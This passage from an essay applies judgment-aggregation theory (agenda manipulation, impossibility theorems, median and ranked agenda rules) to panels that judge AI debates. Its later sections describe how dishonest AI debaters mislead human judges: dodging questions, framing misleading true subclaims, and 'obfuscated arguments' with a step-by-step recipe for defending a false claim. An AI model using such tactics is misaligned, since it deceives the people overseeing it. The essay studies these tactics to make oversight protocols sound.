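If a city uses one such rule for every statement, that rule therefore can't protect every panel from the agenda setter. To protect them all, the city has to give something up, for instance by requiring more than a majority and accepting that some questions will stay undecided. The premise-based rule doesn't avoid this problem, because it gives the same result as the sequential rule with C last, and adopting it amounts to choosing that order.

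### Setting the order in advance

Peleg and Zamir accept that order matters and propose to settle it beforehand, outside the procedure. Their sequential majority procedure is the sequential priority rule with an explicit way to break ties on panels with an even number of members. They argue that the doctrinal paradox has a rational solution given an order, and that every problem has a natural order. In the contract case, the court should decide whether the contract is valid and whether the defendant broke it before deciding liability.

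"Premises first" can favor either side, though it sounds neutral. On the triage panel, it is the order the system's supporter would ask for. If the premises were alternative grounds for C, it would suit the opponent. It also assumes everyone knows which statements are the premises, which the committee choosing between Bonn and Berlin could not take for granted.

Peleg and Zamir prove that their procedure is the only one that satisfies five conditions. The condition they call most important lets the decision at each step depend on the panel's earlier decisions and on the judges' views of the current statement, but not on how the judges voted before. A decision that passed by one vote therefore binds as firmly as a unanimous one, which is how three votes of 2 to 1 can defeat a vote of 0 to 3 in List's government. Courts may have good reasons to want that finality, but on a contested question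 the procedure discards the narrowness of a vote, which shows how divided informed opinion is.

They also prove that the panel's answer to C stays the same if judges change their minds about a statement that has no logical bearing on C, directly or through a chain of other statements. A debater therefore can't shift the verdict by swaying the judges on something unconnected, but the result doesn't rule out shifting it with a subclaim whose logical connection to C is contrived.

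Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, apply the procedure to judgments about what must or may be the case, rather than what is the case. They prove that even very simple sets of these judgments can be so tightly connected that one judge decides everything under any rule that meets two mild-looking conditions. The group must accept whatever all its members accept, and the rule must treat a statement and its denial symmetrically.

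The sequential majority procedure avoids this because each decision takes the earlier ones into account. Every step therefore requires checking whether the earlier decisions already force an answer, which can be slow in a complicated logic. Nagai and Ono show that in their setting this check reduces to a simple geometrical question. Each statement corresponds to a set of points on a circle, and the accepted statements force another one when their points cover all of its points. In the simplest case, the running time of the whole procedure is proportional to the number of statements multiplied by the length of the stretch that each one covers. This makes the procedure fast, but Nagai and Ono take the order as given and leave open who should choose it.

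They also describe a simpler method that has no order. The group votes on every statement, keeps those that pass, and adds whatever they imply, even if a majority voted against it. The triage panel would approve the system under this method. Accepted statements can overrule rejected ones but never the reverse, so the advantage shifts to whoever decides which statements the panel considers in positive form.

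### Judges who vote against their own views

Fixing the order stops debaters from choosing it, but a judge can still use an early vote to influence a later decision. In List's government example, suppose taxes are decided first and defence last. Member 3 wants more spending on both health care and defence, and cares most about defence. If she votes honestly, the health care increase passes and the defence increase fails. If she votes against the health care increase, it fails by 2 to 1, which leaves the government money to spend, so the defence increase passes.

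The same can happen on the triage panel when it decides P, then Q, then C. Judge 3 thinks the time saved is trivial but has no complaint about fairness. By voting that the errors are unfair, judge 3 can defeat Q and therefore the whole system. Judge 2 could do the same by voting against P. Peleg and Zamir make this point about the contract case, where a judge who thinks the contract invalid can block liability by denying that the defendant broke it. Judge 1 can't counter this, having already voted yes on everything. So a single dishonest vote can defeat the supporter even in the order that favours the supporter when judges are honest. If judge 3 casts that vote, the panel rejects the system, as most of the judges wanted, but it also finds the errors unfair, which most of them think is false.

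A lie like this works only if the judge's vote is decisive. On a panel of 99 divided into the same three groups, each premise passes by 66 to 33, so 17 judges would have to misreport together to defeat a premise.

In a third theorem, List proves that no judge has an incentive to misreport if the order makes no difference. The theorem assumes that an extra vote for a proposition never counts against it. It also assumes that if one outcome matches a judge's views at least as well as another on every proposition, the judge likes it at least as much.

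The theorem needs an assumption that List doesn't state, which is that the order remains irrelevant after a judge votes falsely. His proof relies on this, and the result can fail without it. Suppose judge 3 thinks the time saving trivial and the errors unfair, while judges 1 and 2 keep their original views. Majorities now accept P, reject Q and reject C. These positions are consistent, so all six orders give the same record. But if judge 3 falsely votes that the errors are fair, the panel's votes match those in the original triage case, where order does matter. If the order is Q, C, P, then Q passes, C fails, and the two decisions force the panel to reject P. Judge 3 now disagrees with the panel on fairness but agrees with it on waiting times, and gains overall if waiting times matter more to that judge.

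The damage in this example is limited to the reasons. When the agenda contains only P, Q and C, the panel is odd, and the honest votes make the order irrelevant, a single false vote can't change the answer to C. If a judge opposes C but the panel accepts it, that judge faces a majority who accept all three statements. A judge who supports C already votes for everything that could help it. List's guarantee holds in full if false votes, like honest ones, are restricted to a range of opinions within which the order never matters.

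These incentives arise only for judges who care about the outcome. An AI judge trained only to answer each question accurately may have no reason to misreport, but people who judge a contested question often have a stake in it. List points out that agreeing on a path in advance addresses agenda setting but not misreporting.

### Why a single judge is not exempt

By List's theorems, a judge with a consistent and deductively closed set of views gives the same answers in any order. Real people may not have such views, especially on matters they haven't thought through. List imagines someone who finds each of the following plausible when considering it alone:

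- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If they should be free to do so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces youth crime.
- If it reduces youth crime, it is justifiable.
- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

If this person starts with the two statements about freedom, they must conclude that national service is not justifiable. When they then accept that it reduces crime, they have to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If they start with the two statements about crime, they must conclude that national service is justifiable. When they then accept that freedom would rule it out, they have to deny that young people should be free to plan their own lives. Every inference is valid in both orders, so each debater would want to open with the pair of statements that supports their side.

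Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use this model to explain framing effects, in which people's answers to a question depend on how it is presented. Their best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When Tversky and Kahneman described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

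Gold and List suggest that many people believe both that it isn't worth taking the risk that nobody will be saved and that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death. Each principle sounds reasonable, but they lead to opposite choices of programme. People think of the first principle first when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and of the second when they are described in terms of deaths. Whichever principle they think of first determines their choice before the other can affect it.

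Gold and List explain reversals of preference between gambles in a similar way. In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one bet offered an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1. Another offered a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents. Both are worth $1.40 on average. People tended to choose the first bet but to set a higher selling price on the second. On Gold and List's account, people think first about the chance of winning when they choose between bets, but first about the size of the prize when they set a price.

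On this account, a framing effect requires that the person's dispositions be inconsistent with respect to the final question and that the two presentations lead the person down different paths. Gold and List offer psychological evidence for the second requirement but say that it needs more research. Tversky and Kahneman gave the two descriptions to different groups, so their experiment did not show any individual changing sides. Some logically possible paths may be psychologically impossible. Gold and List leave open whether people revise factual beliefs to fit value judgments they have already made. A panel's rules can require it to do this. When the triage panel decides C, then P, then Q, it derives a factual finding about the system's errors from its refusal to approve the system.

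Asking judges to check their views for contradictions may help less than one would hope. The person in the national service example never accepts both a statement and its explicit denial. To find the conflict, they would have to work out what their views imply together, which gets harder as the number of views grows. Gold and List also cite evidence that some people keep inconsistent choices even after someone points out the inconsistency.

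The order of subclaims can change a judge's verdict even when the judge's beliefs are coherent. Suppose a claim is true if and only if four premises are all true, and a judge thinks each premise is 80% likely, independently of the others. The probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If the judge must accept whatever is more likely than not, the judge accepts each premise but rejects the claim. Under the sequential priority rule, a debater who gets the four premises decided first wins the claim, even though the judge thinks it is probably false. If the claim is decided first, the judge rejects it, accepts three of the premises, and must then reject the fourth despite thinking it 80% likely.

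The order can change the verdict because the judge turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers. A judge who reported probabilities and multiplied them would give the claim 0.41 whichever premise came first. With only three such premises, the claim would have a probability of about 0.51, and the yes-or-no judge would accept it whatever order the premises came in. List's model leaves out degrees of belief, though he suggests adding them and thinks the yes-or-no version suits value judgments better than factual ones.

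## Which voting rules and which panels resist the choice of decomposition

In the triage case, the city could stop debaters from steering the verdict with a voting rule that gives the same answers whatever propositions the panel votes on. However, Dietrich proved that, on almost every agenda, such a rule would let one judge decide everything. Other rules give partial protection but have various drawbacks, and some panels need no protection because of the views their members hold.

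### Three degrees of protection

Dietrich imagines an agenda setter who picks one agenda from a permitted range, while the judges' views stay fixed. He defines three standards that a panel's answers could meet:

- Basic insensitivity: if a proposition appears on two permitted agendas, the panel gives it the same answer on both.
- Full insensitivity: the panel's implied answers don't change either. If one agenda leads the panel to accept P and Q, and so to imply C, no other agenda leads it to deny C.
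- Focal insensitivity: explicit and implied answers stay the same on any proposition that every judge accepts, but may vary on the rest.

The central bank's chair took "prices will rise" off the agenda and let the board imply it, which violates full insensitivity but not basic insensitivity. Nehring's tort case violates even focal insensitivity, because the votes on duty, negligence and causation make the defendant pay even though every judge thinks he owes nothing.

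Basic insensitivity requires the panel's answer to each proposition to depend only on the judges' views of that proposition. Suppose one permitted agenda contains only C. The panel must then decide C using only the votes on C. If its answer must be the same on a longer agenda, the votes on other propositions can't affect it there either. Full insensitivity extends this condition to every proposition one can build from those on the agenda.

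If a panel whose members agree on everything adopts their common view, as Dietrich assumes here, focal insensitivity requires the panel to respect every consensus, even an implicit one. When each judge's views imply a statement, the panel's answers must imply it too, even if nobody put it to the vote. The panel's full set of answers must then always match some judge's full set, though not always the same judge's. This is because every judge implicitly accepts the statement "judge 1 is right about everything on the agenda, or judge 2 is, or judge 3 is", so the panel must accept it too, and its answers must match one of theirs. The court in the tort case fails this requirement because it accepts all three premises, which no judge does.

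This condition is strong, and one can reasonably reject it. All three triage judges accept that the system either saves enough time or treats patients fairly, but judge 2 accepts this because of the time saved and judge 3 because of the fairness, so it isn't obvious that their agreement should bind the panel. Dietrich himself points out that the condition requires a group whose members all rank the same option second to rank it second too, whereas common methods such as the Borda count, which awards points for rank, sometimes put it first.

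### Why one judge ends up in charge

Dietrich's theorem concerns rules that give consistent and complete answers for every panel of at least three consistent judges. If such a rule decides proposition by proposition and respects every consensus, then one judge is a dictator, whose answers the panel always adopts. There are two exceptions:

- Very small agendas, with at most two propositions (counting a proposition and its denial as one). Majority voting works here because any two majorities share at least one judge, and the panel's two answers are that judge's answers.
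- Nested agendas, whose propositions form a chain in which each implies the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and "by at most 3%". Each judge has a cut-off point on the chain, and the majority follows the judge with the median cut-off.

The triage agenda of P, Q and C is neither small enough nor nested. The idea of the proof is to look at winning coalitions, meaning groups of judges whose support is enough to get a proposition accepted:

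1. The same coalitions win on every proposition. Suppose a group of judges accepts both P and Q, and everyone else rejects both. Every judge then implicitly accepts that P and Q stand or fall together, so the panel must accept both or neither. On any agenda that isn't nested, a chain of such comparisons connects every pair of propositions.
2. If two coalitions win, the judges who belong to both also form a winning coalition. Let one winning coalition accept P and another accept Q. The panel accepts both and must therefore accept C, which only the judges in both coalitions support.
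3. Out of any coalition and the rest of the panel, exactly one wins, because the panel must accept either a proposition or its denial.
4. Take the smallest winning coalition and suppose it has two or more members. By step 3, either one of its members wins alone or everyone except that member wins. In the second case, step 2 makes the coalition without that member a winning one. Either way there is a smaller winning coalition, which is a contradiction. So the smallest has one member, the dictator.

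Step 2 is the discursive dilemma again, with judge 1 as the only member of both majorities.

A city could settle for basic insensitivity and give up implicit consensus, and on the triage agenda it can do this without a dictator. The panel accepts P, Q or C only if every judge accepts it, and otherwise records it as false. All the judges accept C exactly when they all accept P and all accept Q, so the record is always consistent. But a single judge can then make the city declare that the system's errors fall unfairly.

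Even this rule fails on richer agendas. If the committee choosing between Bonn and Berlin applies it to all four of its statements, none has unanimous support, so the committee records that parliament stays in Bonn, that the government stays in Bonn, and that the two are not in the same city. An older theorem, which Dietrich takes from his work with List and from Dokow and Holzman, shows that on agendas as tightly connected as this one, any rule that decides proposition by proposition and adopts the view of a panel that agrees on everything has a dictator. Full insensitivity is even harder to achieve, because it leads to dictatorship, or to answers that never depend on the judges, whenever the agenda contains at least two distinct propositions.

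Dietrich concludes that almost every rule in the literature is open to agenda manipulation, but in different ways and to different degrees. The differences in degree matter to a city choosing a rule.

### Rules that survive translation

The Bonn and Berlin committee could describe the same four plans in several equivalent ways. Cariani and colleagues call a rule translation invariant if the choice of description never matters. Translating the judges' views into an equivalent description and then applying such a rule gives the same result as applying it first and then translating the verdict.

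They prove that, unless there are very few propositions, exactly one family of rules, which they call sectarian, has this property. A sectarian rule sorts the judges into groups that agree about everything, chooses a group by looking only at who agrees with whom, and adopts that group's views. The most natural example is a plurality rule, under which the largest group wins and a fixed ranking of the judges breaks ties. The theorem requires at least log₂(n + 2) independent propositions for n judges, which means three propositions for a panel of three and four for a panel of seven.

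The main step in the proof assumes that the panel adopts a set of views that no judge holds, and that at least one other set also has no supporters. A translation can swap these two sets and leave all the others unchanged. The judges' views stay the same, so the verdict must too, but invariance requires it to change to the other set. The panel must therefore always adopt the views of some judge, as respect for every implicit consensus also requires.

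This argument fails with fewer propositions, and stranger rules then pass the test of translation invariance. In the Bonn and Berlin committee, for example, the three members each want a different one of the four possible plans, and a rule that picks the plan nobody wants would pass.

An invariant rule cannot treat the judges equally. When every judge holds a different set of views, each group has one member, and the rule can only choose between them based on the judges' identities. On the triage panel, a plurality rule that breaks ties in favour of the lowest number follows judge 1 and approves the system. If the city had numbered the judges differently, it would have refused. Cariani and colleagues also show that every such rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a judge for voting falsely, so preventing a fight over the description can lead to strategic voting.

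They recover equal treatment by letting the panel leave questions open. The panel accepts only what is common to all the sets of views that tie for the most supporters. On the triage panel all three sets tie, and they share only the claim that at least one of P and Q is true, so the panel accepts that claim and gives no answer on C.

Translation invariance covers different descriptions of the same issues, but not the addition of new issues. Suppose four of seven judges share one set of views that favours the system, and the other three share one that opposes it. The opposing debater asks the panel to rule also on whether the system's manual is clear. If the four supporters split two against two on this and the three opposing judges agree with each other, those three become the largest group and win under the plurality rule. Under that rule, two judges who differ only about the manual count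 as no closer than two who differ about everything. Cariani and colleagues admit that such rules may look too holistic, and suggest applying them only to the propositions relevant to the question, but they leave open how to decide which propositions are relevant.

### Letting the tallies set the order

Some rules take the order of the propositions from the votes, so nobody has to set it. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, describe two important ones:

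- The ranked agenda rule lists all the statements and their denials by number of supporters. The panel goes down the list and accepts each one unless it contradicts what the panel has already accepted.
- The median rule compares all the consistent and complete sets of answers. For each set, it adds up the votes that the judges cast for the answers in it, and the set with the highest total wins.

The median rule is also the standard distance-based rule, which picks the set of answers with the smallest total distance from the judges' own sets. The distance between two sets is the number of propositions on which they differ.

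Neither rule resolves the original triage case. P, Q and "not C" tie at two votes each under the ranked agenda rule, and the answers of judges 1, 2 and 3 tie at a score of five under the median rule. Both rules therefore need a tie-breaker, and whoever sets it decides whether the system goes into the hospitals.

On larger panels the margins matter. In the earlier panel of five with a lone supporter, P and Q each pass by 3 to 2 and C loses by 1 to 4. Under the ranked agenda rule, the panel rejects C first and can then accept only one of the two premises without contradicting itself. Leaving ties aside, a claim that most judges reject can pass under this rule only if each of its premises has more supporters than the claim has opponents.

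How much protection this gives depends on the number of premises. Suppose a judges accept C and d reject it, and a debater splits C into m joint premises. A premise with more than d supporters has at most a − 1 votes against it. The dissenters cast at least d votes against premises in total, so C can pass only if d ≤ m(a − 1). The supporters of C must therefore make up more than a third of the panel with two premises, and more than a quarter with three. Under the premise-based rule, C can pass with one supporter or even none.

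The choice of propositions still matters. For example, on a panel of nine judges, four might accept both P and Q, three only P, and two only Q.

| | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against | 7–2 | 6–3 | 4–5 |

The panel rejects C if C is the only item on the agenda. If P and Q are also on the agenda, then under the ranked agenda rule the panel accepts P with seven votes and Q with six, and must then accept C. The median rule gives the same result, by 17 votes to 15.

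Both rules also give no protection if C is missing from the agenda. When the panel of five votes only on P and Q, both pass, nothing contradicts them, and C follows as it would under the premise-based rule. A city that adopted either rule would at least have to make the panel vote on the original question too.

An example from Lang and colleagues shows a further weakness of the median rule. Seventeen judges vote on five statements built from p, q, r, s and t.

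| | p and r | p and s | q | p and q | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 judges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 judges | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 7 judges | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Votes for and against | 10–7 | 10–7 | 13–4 | 6–11 | 10–7 |

The ranked agenda rule first accepts q, then rejects "p and q", so it must also reject "p and r" and "p and s". Under the median rule, the panel accepts all five statements, including "p and q", which 11 of the 17 judges reject. Accepting all five gets a total of 49 votes, against 48 for the best alternative. Without "p and s" on the agenda, the totals become 39 for accepting every statement and 41 for the best alternative, and the panel rejects "p and q". Listing two statements that both depend on p gives p extra weight.

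A debater could exploit this simply by getting claims repeated in different words. If the triage panel uses the median rule and the supporter gets each premise listed twice, approval wins by nine votes to eight. If the opponent gets C listed twice instead, refusal wins by seven to six. Exact repetition does not affect the ranked agenda rule, because a copy has the same tally as the original and is accepted or rejected with it.

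*Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) proves that both rules also ignore propositions with no logical connection to C. Adding a question about the manual, which could sway a plurality rule, therefore has no effect on their verdict. Some distance-based rules lack this property. One such rule picks the answers that minimize the distance to the judge who is furthest from them. Suppose three of five judges want the system and find its manual clear, one opposes the system and finds the manual clear, and one opposes the system and finds the manual unclear. If the panel votes only on the system, this rule produces a tie. If it also votes on the manual, the rule rejects the system, because "no system, clear manual" is the only pair of answers that differs from each judge's on at most one question.

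Distance-based rules can't be translation invariant either, unless they treat all disagreements as equally large. Cariani and colleagues prove this, and their committee illustrates it. Member 2 wants to move only parliament, and member 3 only the government. They disagree on two points if we describe the plans by where each institution sits, but on only one if we describe them by where parliament sits and whether the two institutions stay together.

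### Requiring more than a majority

List suggests three ways to escape path-dependence. One is dictatorship, which he calls rather undemocratic. The other two are letting the panel leave some questions open and relying on panels whose views have a suitable structure.

If the panel accepts only what every judge accepts, its answers are always consistent and the order never matters, but it may decide very little. The triage panel would decide none of P, Q and C. If each judge is equally likely to accept both premises, only P, only Q or neither, independently of the others, three judges agree about C 44% of the time and nine judges only 8%. Under this rule, the choice of agenda can't reverse a verdict, but it can prevent one. The tort judges unanimously reject damages, but if a lawyer keeps damages off the agenda, the panel decides nothing.

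A supermajority rule decides more. List shows that the accepted propositions are always consistent if each needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the judges, where m is the number of distinct propositions on the agenda, again counting a proposition and its denial as one. For P, Q and "P and Q", m is 3, so each proposition needs more than two thirds of the judges, or seven out of nine. If P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" all passed, fewer than a third of the judges would have withheld support from each, so at least one judge would have supported all three, which no consistent judge does.

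The order can still determine whether the panel reaches a verdict, as it did for the earlier five-member panel, which needed four votes to accept a proposition. The city can remove this effect by adding, at the end, whatever the accepted propositions imply.

After that change, the choice of agenda still matters, but less. That panel of five reaches no verdict if it votes only on C, but accepts C if it votes on P and Q. A supporter can therefore turn a stalemate into approval, but not a refusal. This is because if more than two thirds of the judges accept each premise, more than a third accept C, so its opponents can't reach two thirds.

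Splitting the question more finely raises the threshold. With four premises and C on the agenda, List's formula requires eight of the nine judges, and with eight premises and C it requires all nine. If the city keeps the system out whenever the panel fails to decide, the opponent has a reason to ask for more premises. In training, the designers would also have to decide how to reward the debaters when nobody wins.

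### Panels whose judges line up

Majority voting can resist the choice of decomposition if the panel meets a condition List calls unidimensional alignment. The condition holds if the judges can be lined up so that, for every proposition on the agenda, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The dividing point can differ between propositions. On an odd panel, the judge in the middle of the line then belongs to every majority, so the panel's answers are exactly that judge's answers. They are consistent if the judge is, and the order of the votes makes no difference.

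The judges on the triage panel can't be lined up. Only judge 3 rejects P and only judge 2 rejects Q, so these two must stand at the ends. Judge 1, the only supporter of C, is then in the middle with an opponent on each side. If judge 3 also thought the errors unfair, the judges would line up in the order 1, 2, 3, and the panel would adopt judge 2's view that the system saves time, treats patients unfairly and should not be used.

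Judges can be aligned even when they disagree. In List's account, it is enough that they share a view of what the disagreement is about, so that they can be placed on a scale such as most liberal to most conservative, and that each proposition appeals to everyone on one side of some point on that scale. The polarized panel mentioned earlier, where supporters believe everything good about the system and opponents believe everything bad, also meets the condition.

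But the judges must line up on every proposition that a debater might list. The central bank's board lines up on growth and inflation. Member 1 expects both, member 3 expects growth without inflation, and member 2 expects neither, so the order 1, 3, 2 works. The chair's second proposition, "growth implies inflation", breaks this order because only member 3, in the middle, rejects it. If three judges all hold different sets of views, a debater can always find a statement that only the middle judge accepts. Alignment therefore protects a panel only if something limits which statements the debaters may list. If more than half of the members share the same complete set of views, the panel is safe whatever the debaters list.

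List left open how often real groups are aligned and how to bring alignment about. Deliberation is the obvious candidate for doing so. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, remarks that people outside courts seem to prefer talking until they reach a consensus, and a discussion would have to achieve less than that to produce alignment.

Some evidence suggests that discussion helps, though it concerns a related pattern in people's rankings of policy options. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean, 2013) used data from deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after studying and discussing an issue. It tested whether the options could be arranged in a line so that each person liked options less the further they were from that person's favourite.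 Participants' rankings came closer to this pattern after deliberation, and not merely because people agreed more. The change was larger on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

The finding is encouraging for panels but not conclusive. The effect was weaker on salient questions, and contested questions are often salient. Lining up on a few policy options is also easier than lining up on every subclaim a debater might devise. The discussions that Carro and colleagues organized after AI debates don't resolve this, since the reported results concern the accuracy of the judgments and not their structure.

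### Judges who care only about the answer

The discussion so far has assumed that judges vote honestly. Dietrich notes that a rule can prevent strategic voting only if it decides proposition by proposition, which the ranked agenda and median rules don't do. The premise-based rule is also open to strategic voting. Dietrich and List (2007) show in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* that if judges vote strategically and care only about the panel's answer to the final question, the premise-based and conclusion-based rules lead to the same answer in equilibrium.

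When C requires both P and Q, voting against both premises can help a judge who opposes C and can never hurt, however the other judges vote and whatever this judge thinks of the premises. A judge who supports C already votes for both. Each premise then gets as many votes as C would get in a direct vote. On the triage panel, judges 2 and 3 vote against both P and Q, so both premises fail by 1 to 2 and the city keeps the system out.

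In this case the debater who proposed the premises gains nothing, but the recorded reasons become worthless, because the city would declare that the system saves too little time and that its errors fall unfairly, although two of the three judges disagree with each finding. If the judges care about getting each premise right, the premise-based rule gives them no reason to lie, because a false vote can only move the panel's finding on a premise away from what the judge believes. The debater's choice of premises then has its full effect. AI judges trained only for accuracy could therefore leave a panel more exposed to the choice of decomposition than judges with a stake in the answer.

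The equivalence also requires premises that a judge can consistently reject together. "C or X" and "C or not X" together entail C, but a judge who rejects both contradicts themselves. If the city accepts only consistent ballots, two opponents of C on a panel of three can each vote against only one of these premises. To defeat C, they must both vote against the same one, and if they don't consult each other, they may choose different ones.

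## What AI debate protocols let debaters decompose, and what they check

Researchers who design AI debates have tried for years to guard against bad decompositions. They have mostly worried about a debater who hides a false step among many true ones, rather than one who exploits disagreement among the judges. Their protocols, meaning the rules of the debate, differ in who proposes the subclaims, who picks the one to pursue, and how they prevent bad decompositions.

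### The opponent looks for the flaw

The rules of the prime-counting game fix every split in advance, so Alice has almost no choice in how to decompose the question, and Bob picks which half to pursue. In a debate in ordinary language, neither debater is assigned to split the question. Each makes whatever points seem useful, and the opponent's reply determines which point the debate follows.

Irving and colleagues protect the judge with the rule that a debater only has to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. In competitive debating, by contrast, judges penalize a team that leaves arguments unanswered. Without the rule, a short exchange could not stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments. The rule needs adjusting when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, because each piece is easy to attack alone. The debaters can then state their confidence in each point,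 so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other debater overstated it.

All this assumes that Bob can find the false part. In theory he always can, because the 2018 paper's mathematical results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge who can only make quick checks can then settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Real debaters have limited computing power, and finding the flaw in an argument can be much harder than writing it.

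### Splits that are true in every part and still mislead

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of debate that the team ran with people at OpenAI in late 2019. Two debaters who understood a tricky physics problem argued about it before a judge who didn't, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. One problem asked whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

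In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. They also often broke the problem down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack the other side's framework than when they presented their own.

The team therefore gave both debaters the power to decompose:

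1. Both debaters present an argument at the same time, each made up of two to four claims.
2. Each debater may object to the other's claims, or to the overall structure of the other's argument.
3. The debater who faces an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The rules don't say who picks it, and the team let the dishonest debater pick, to make the test harder.
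5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its depth limit, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes later changes to these rules. In every round, the debaters can turn to an extra question: which answer looks better given the subquestions and their answers? An honest debater who faces true but misleading subclaims can choose this question and argue that the subclaims don't support the conclusion. To pursue any branch, a debater must give up a small part of its score. If neither debater is willing, the debate ends. If one is, that debater picks the branch, and if both are, a random draw decides which of them picks. This penalty discourages a dishonest debater from reopening the same question forever.

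### When neither debater can find the flaw

These rules still rely on the honest debater knowing where to object. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often prevent this with what they call obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has many steps, a few of which are false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the two debates look much the same to the judge.

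Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater who denies that it has factors can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and no factor above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could use that ability to factor the number.

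They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. The first premise is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The debater can then defend each premise in the same way. To support A, for instance, the debater picks a statement B and argues that B implies A, and that A follows from this implication. Two rounds of splitting produce four steps, exactly one of which is false, and further rounds make the chance that any given step is false as small as the debater likes.

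The central bank's chair used a pair of premises of the same form, with GDP growth as A. He picked a statement that divided his opponents, whereas an obfuscating debater picks one whose truth neither debater knows. The votes against the chair's conclusion were split between the two premises, so neither premise lost. The debater similarly spreads the doubt across steps so that no single step looks suspicious.

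Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and honest arguments didn't look very different from these. In one example, less than half of the honest argument already took about 30 steps. The widest disagreement over a final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

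They concluded that people can trust an argument only if checking random steps would expose a flaw. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if it is correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols make each of these conditions a rule.

### Writing everything out, or estimating where the error lies

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. But according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, these protocols require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For example, a debater defending a piece of software would have to document every part of it in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

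Prover-estimator debate lets the debaters split questions again, but changes their jobs. Alice, the prover, proposes the subclaims and also picks the one to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only has to state probabilities:

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims, and Bob says how likely the possible combinations of answers are.
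3. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the claim that Alice has just split. Alice says whether his earlier figure was too high or too low, and gains or loses the difference depending on whether she is right.
4. Alice picks a subclaim to split next, and Bob's probability for it becomes the figure to test.
5. The stakes rise in each round. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

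Suppose Alice splits a false claim into q subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob no longer has to find the false one, because he can give each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false, and Alice then has to find an error in those probabilities. She will probably pick a true subclaim, where his estimate is off by only 1/q, so she gains very little.

Under this design, Bob could also defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims, so Alice needs what the paper calls a stable decomposition. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer derived for the whole claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. If Alice can find only unstable decompositions, she loses even when she is right. The paper defends this as the safer error, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims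 from false ones when both rest on unstable decompositions. It also argues that people should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments.

A July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability, which had used conditional probabilities and led to a mistake in the main theorem. The corrected guarantee against dishonesty holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so developers would have to train him to respond to her current strategy.

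### A fixed rule and subclaims made up along the way

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the requirement of stability but replaces Bob's estimates with a test and a random draw. Its protocol separates the subclaims of a decomposition from the rule that joins them, which earlier sections treated together.

They call the rule a one-step aggregator. It is a simple procedure that computes the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims, and everyone agrees on it before the debate. The simplest aggregator is conjunction, under which a claim is true if all its subclaims are. Another might count a claim as true if most published papers in a field support it. The aggregator can reject a split as invalid or too hard to verify, and a debater who proposes a rejected split loses immediately. For every split it accepts, correct answers to the subclaims must produce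 the correct answer to the claim.

Alice comes up with the subclaims as the debate goes on. Li and colleagues contrast this with a method by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), which requires an explicit description of the whole computation at the start.

Their running example is an AI agent that has carried out a social science study. Alice defends one of its modelling assumptions by claiming that most papers in the field support it. Suppose the field has 600 papers and Alice says that 400 of them do. If the majority doesn't support the assumption, she must be wrong about at least 100 of those 400. Bob can pick one of the 400 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice had instead said that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

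### Measuring how well an error can hide

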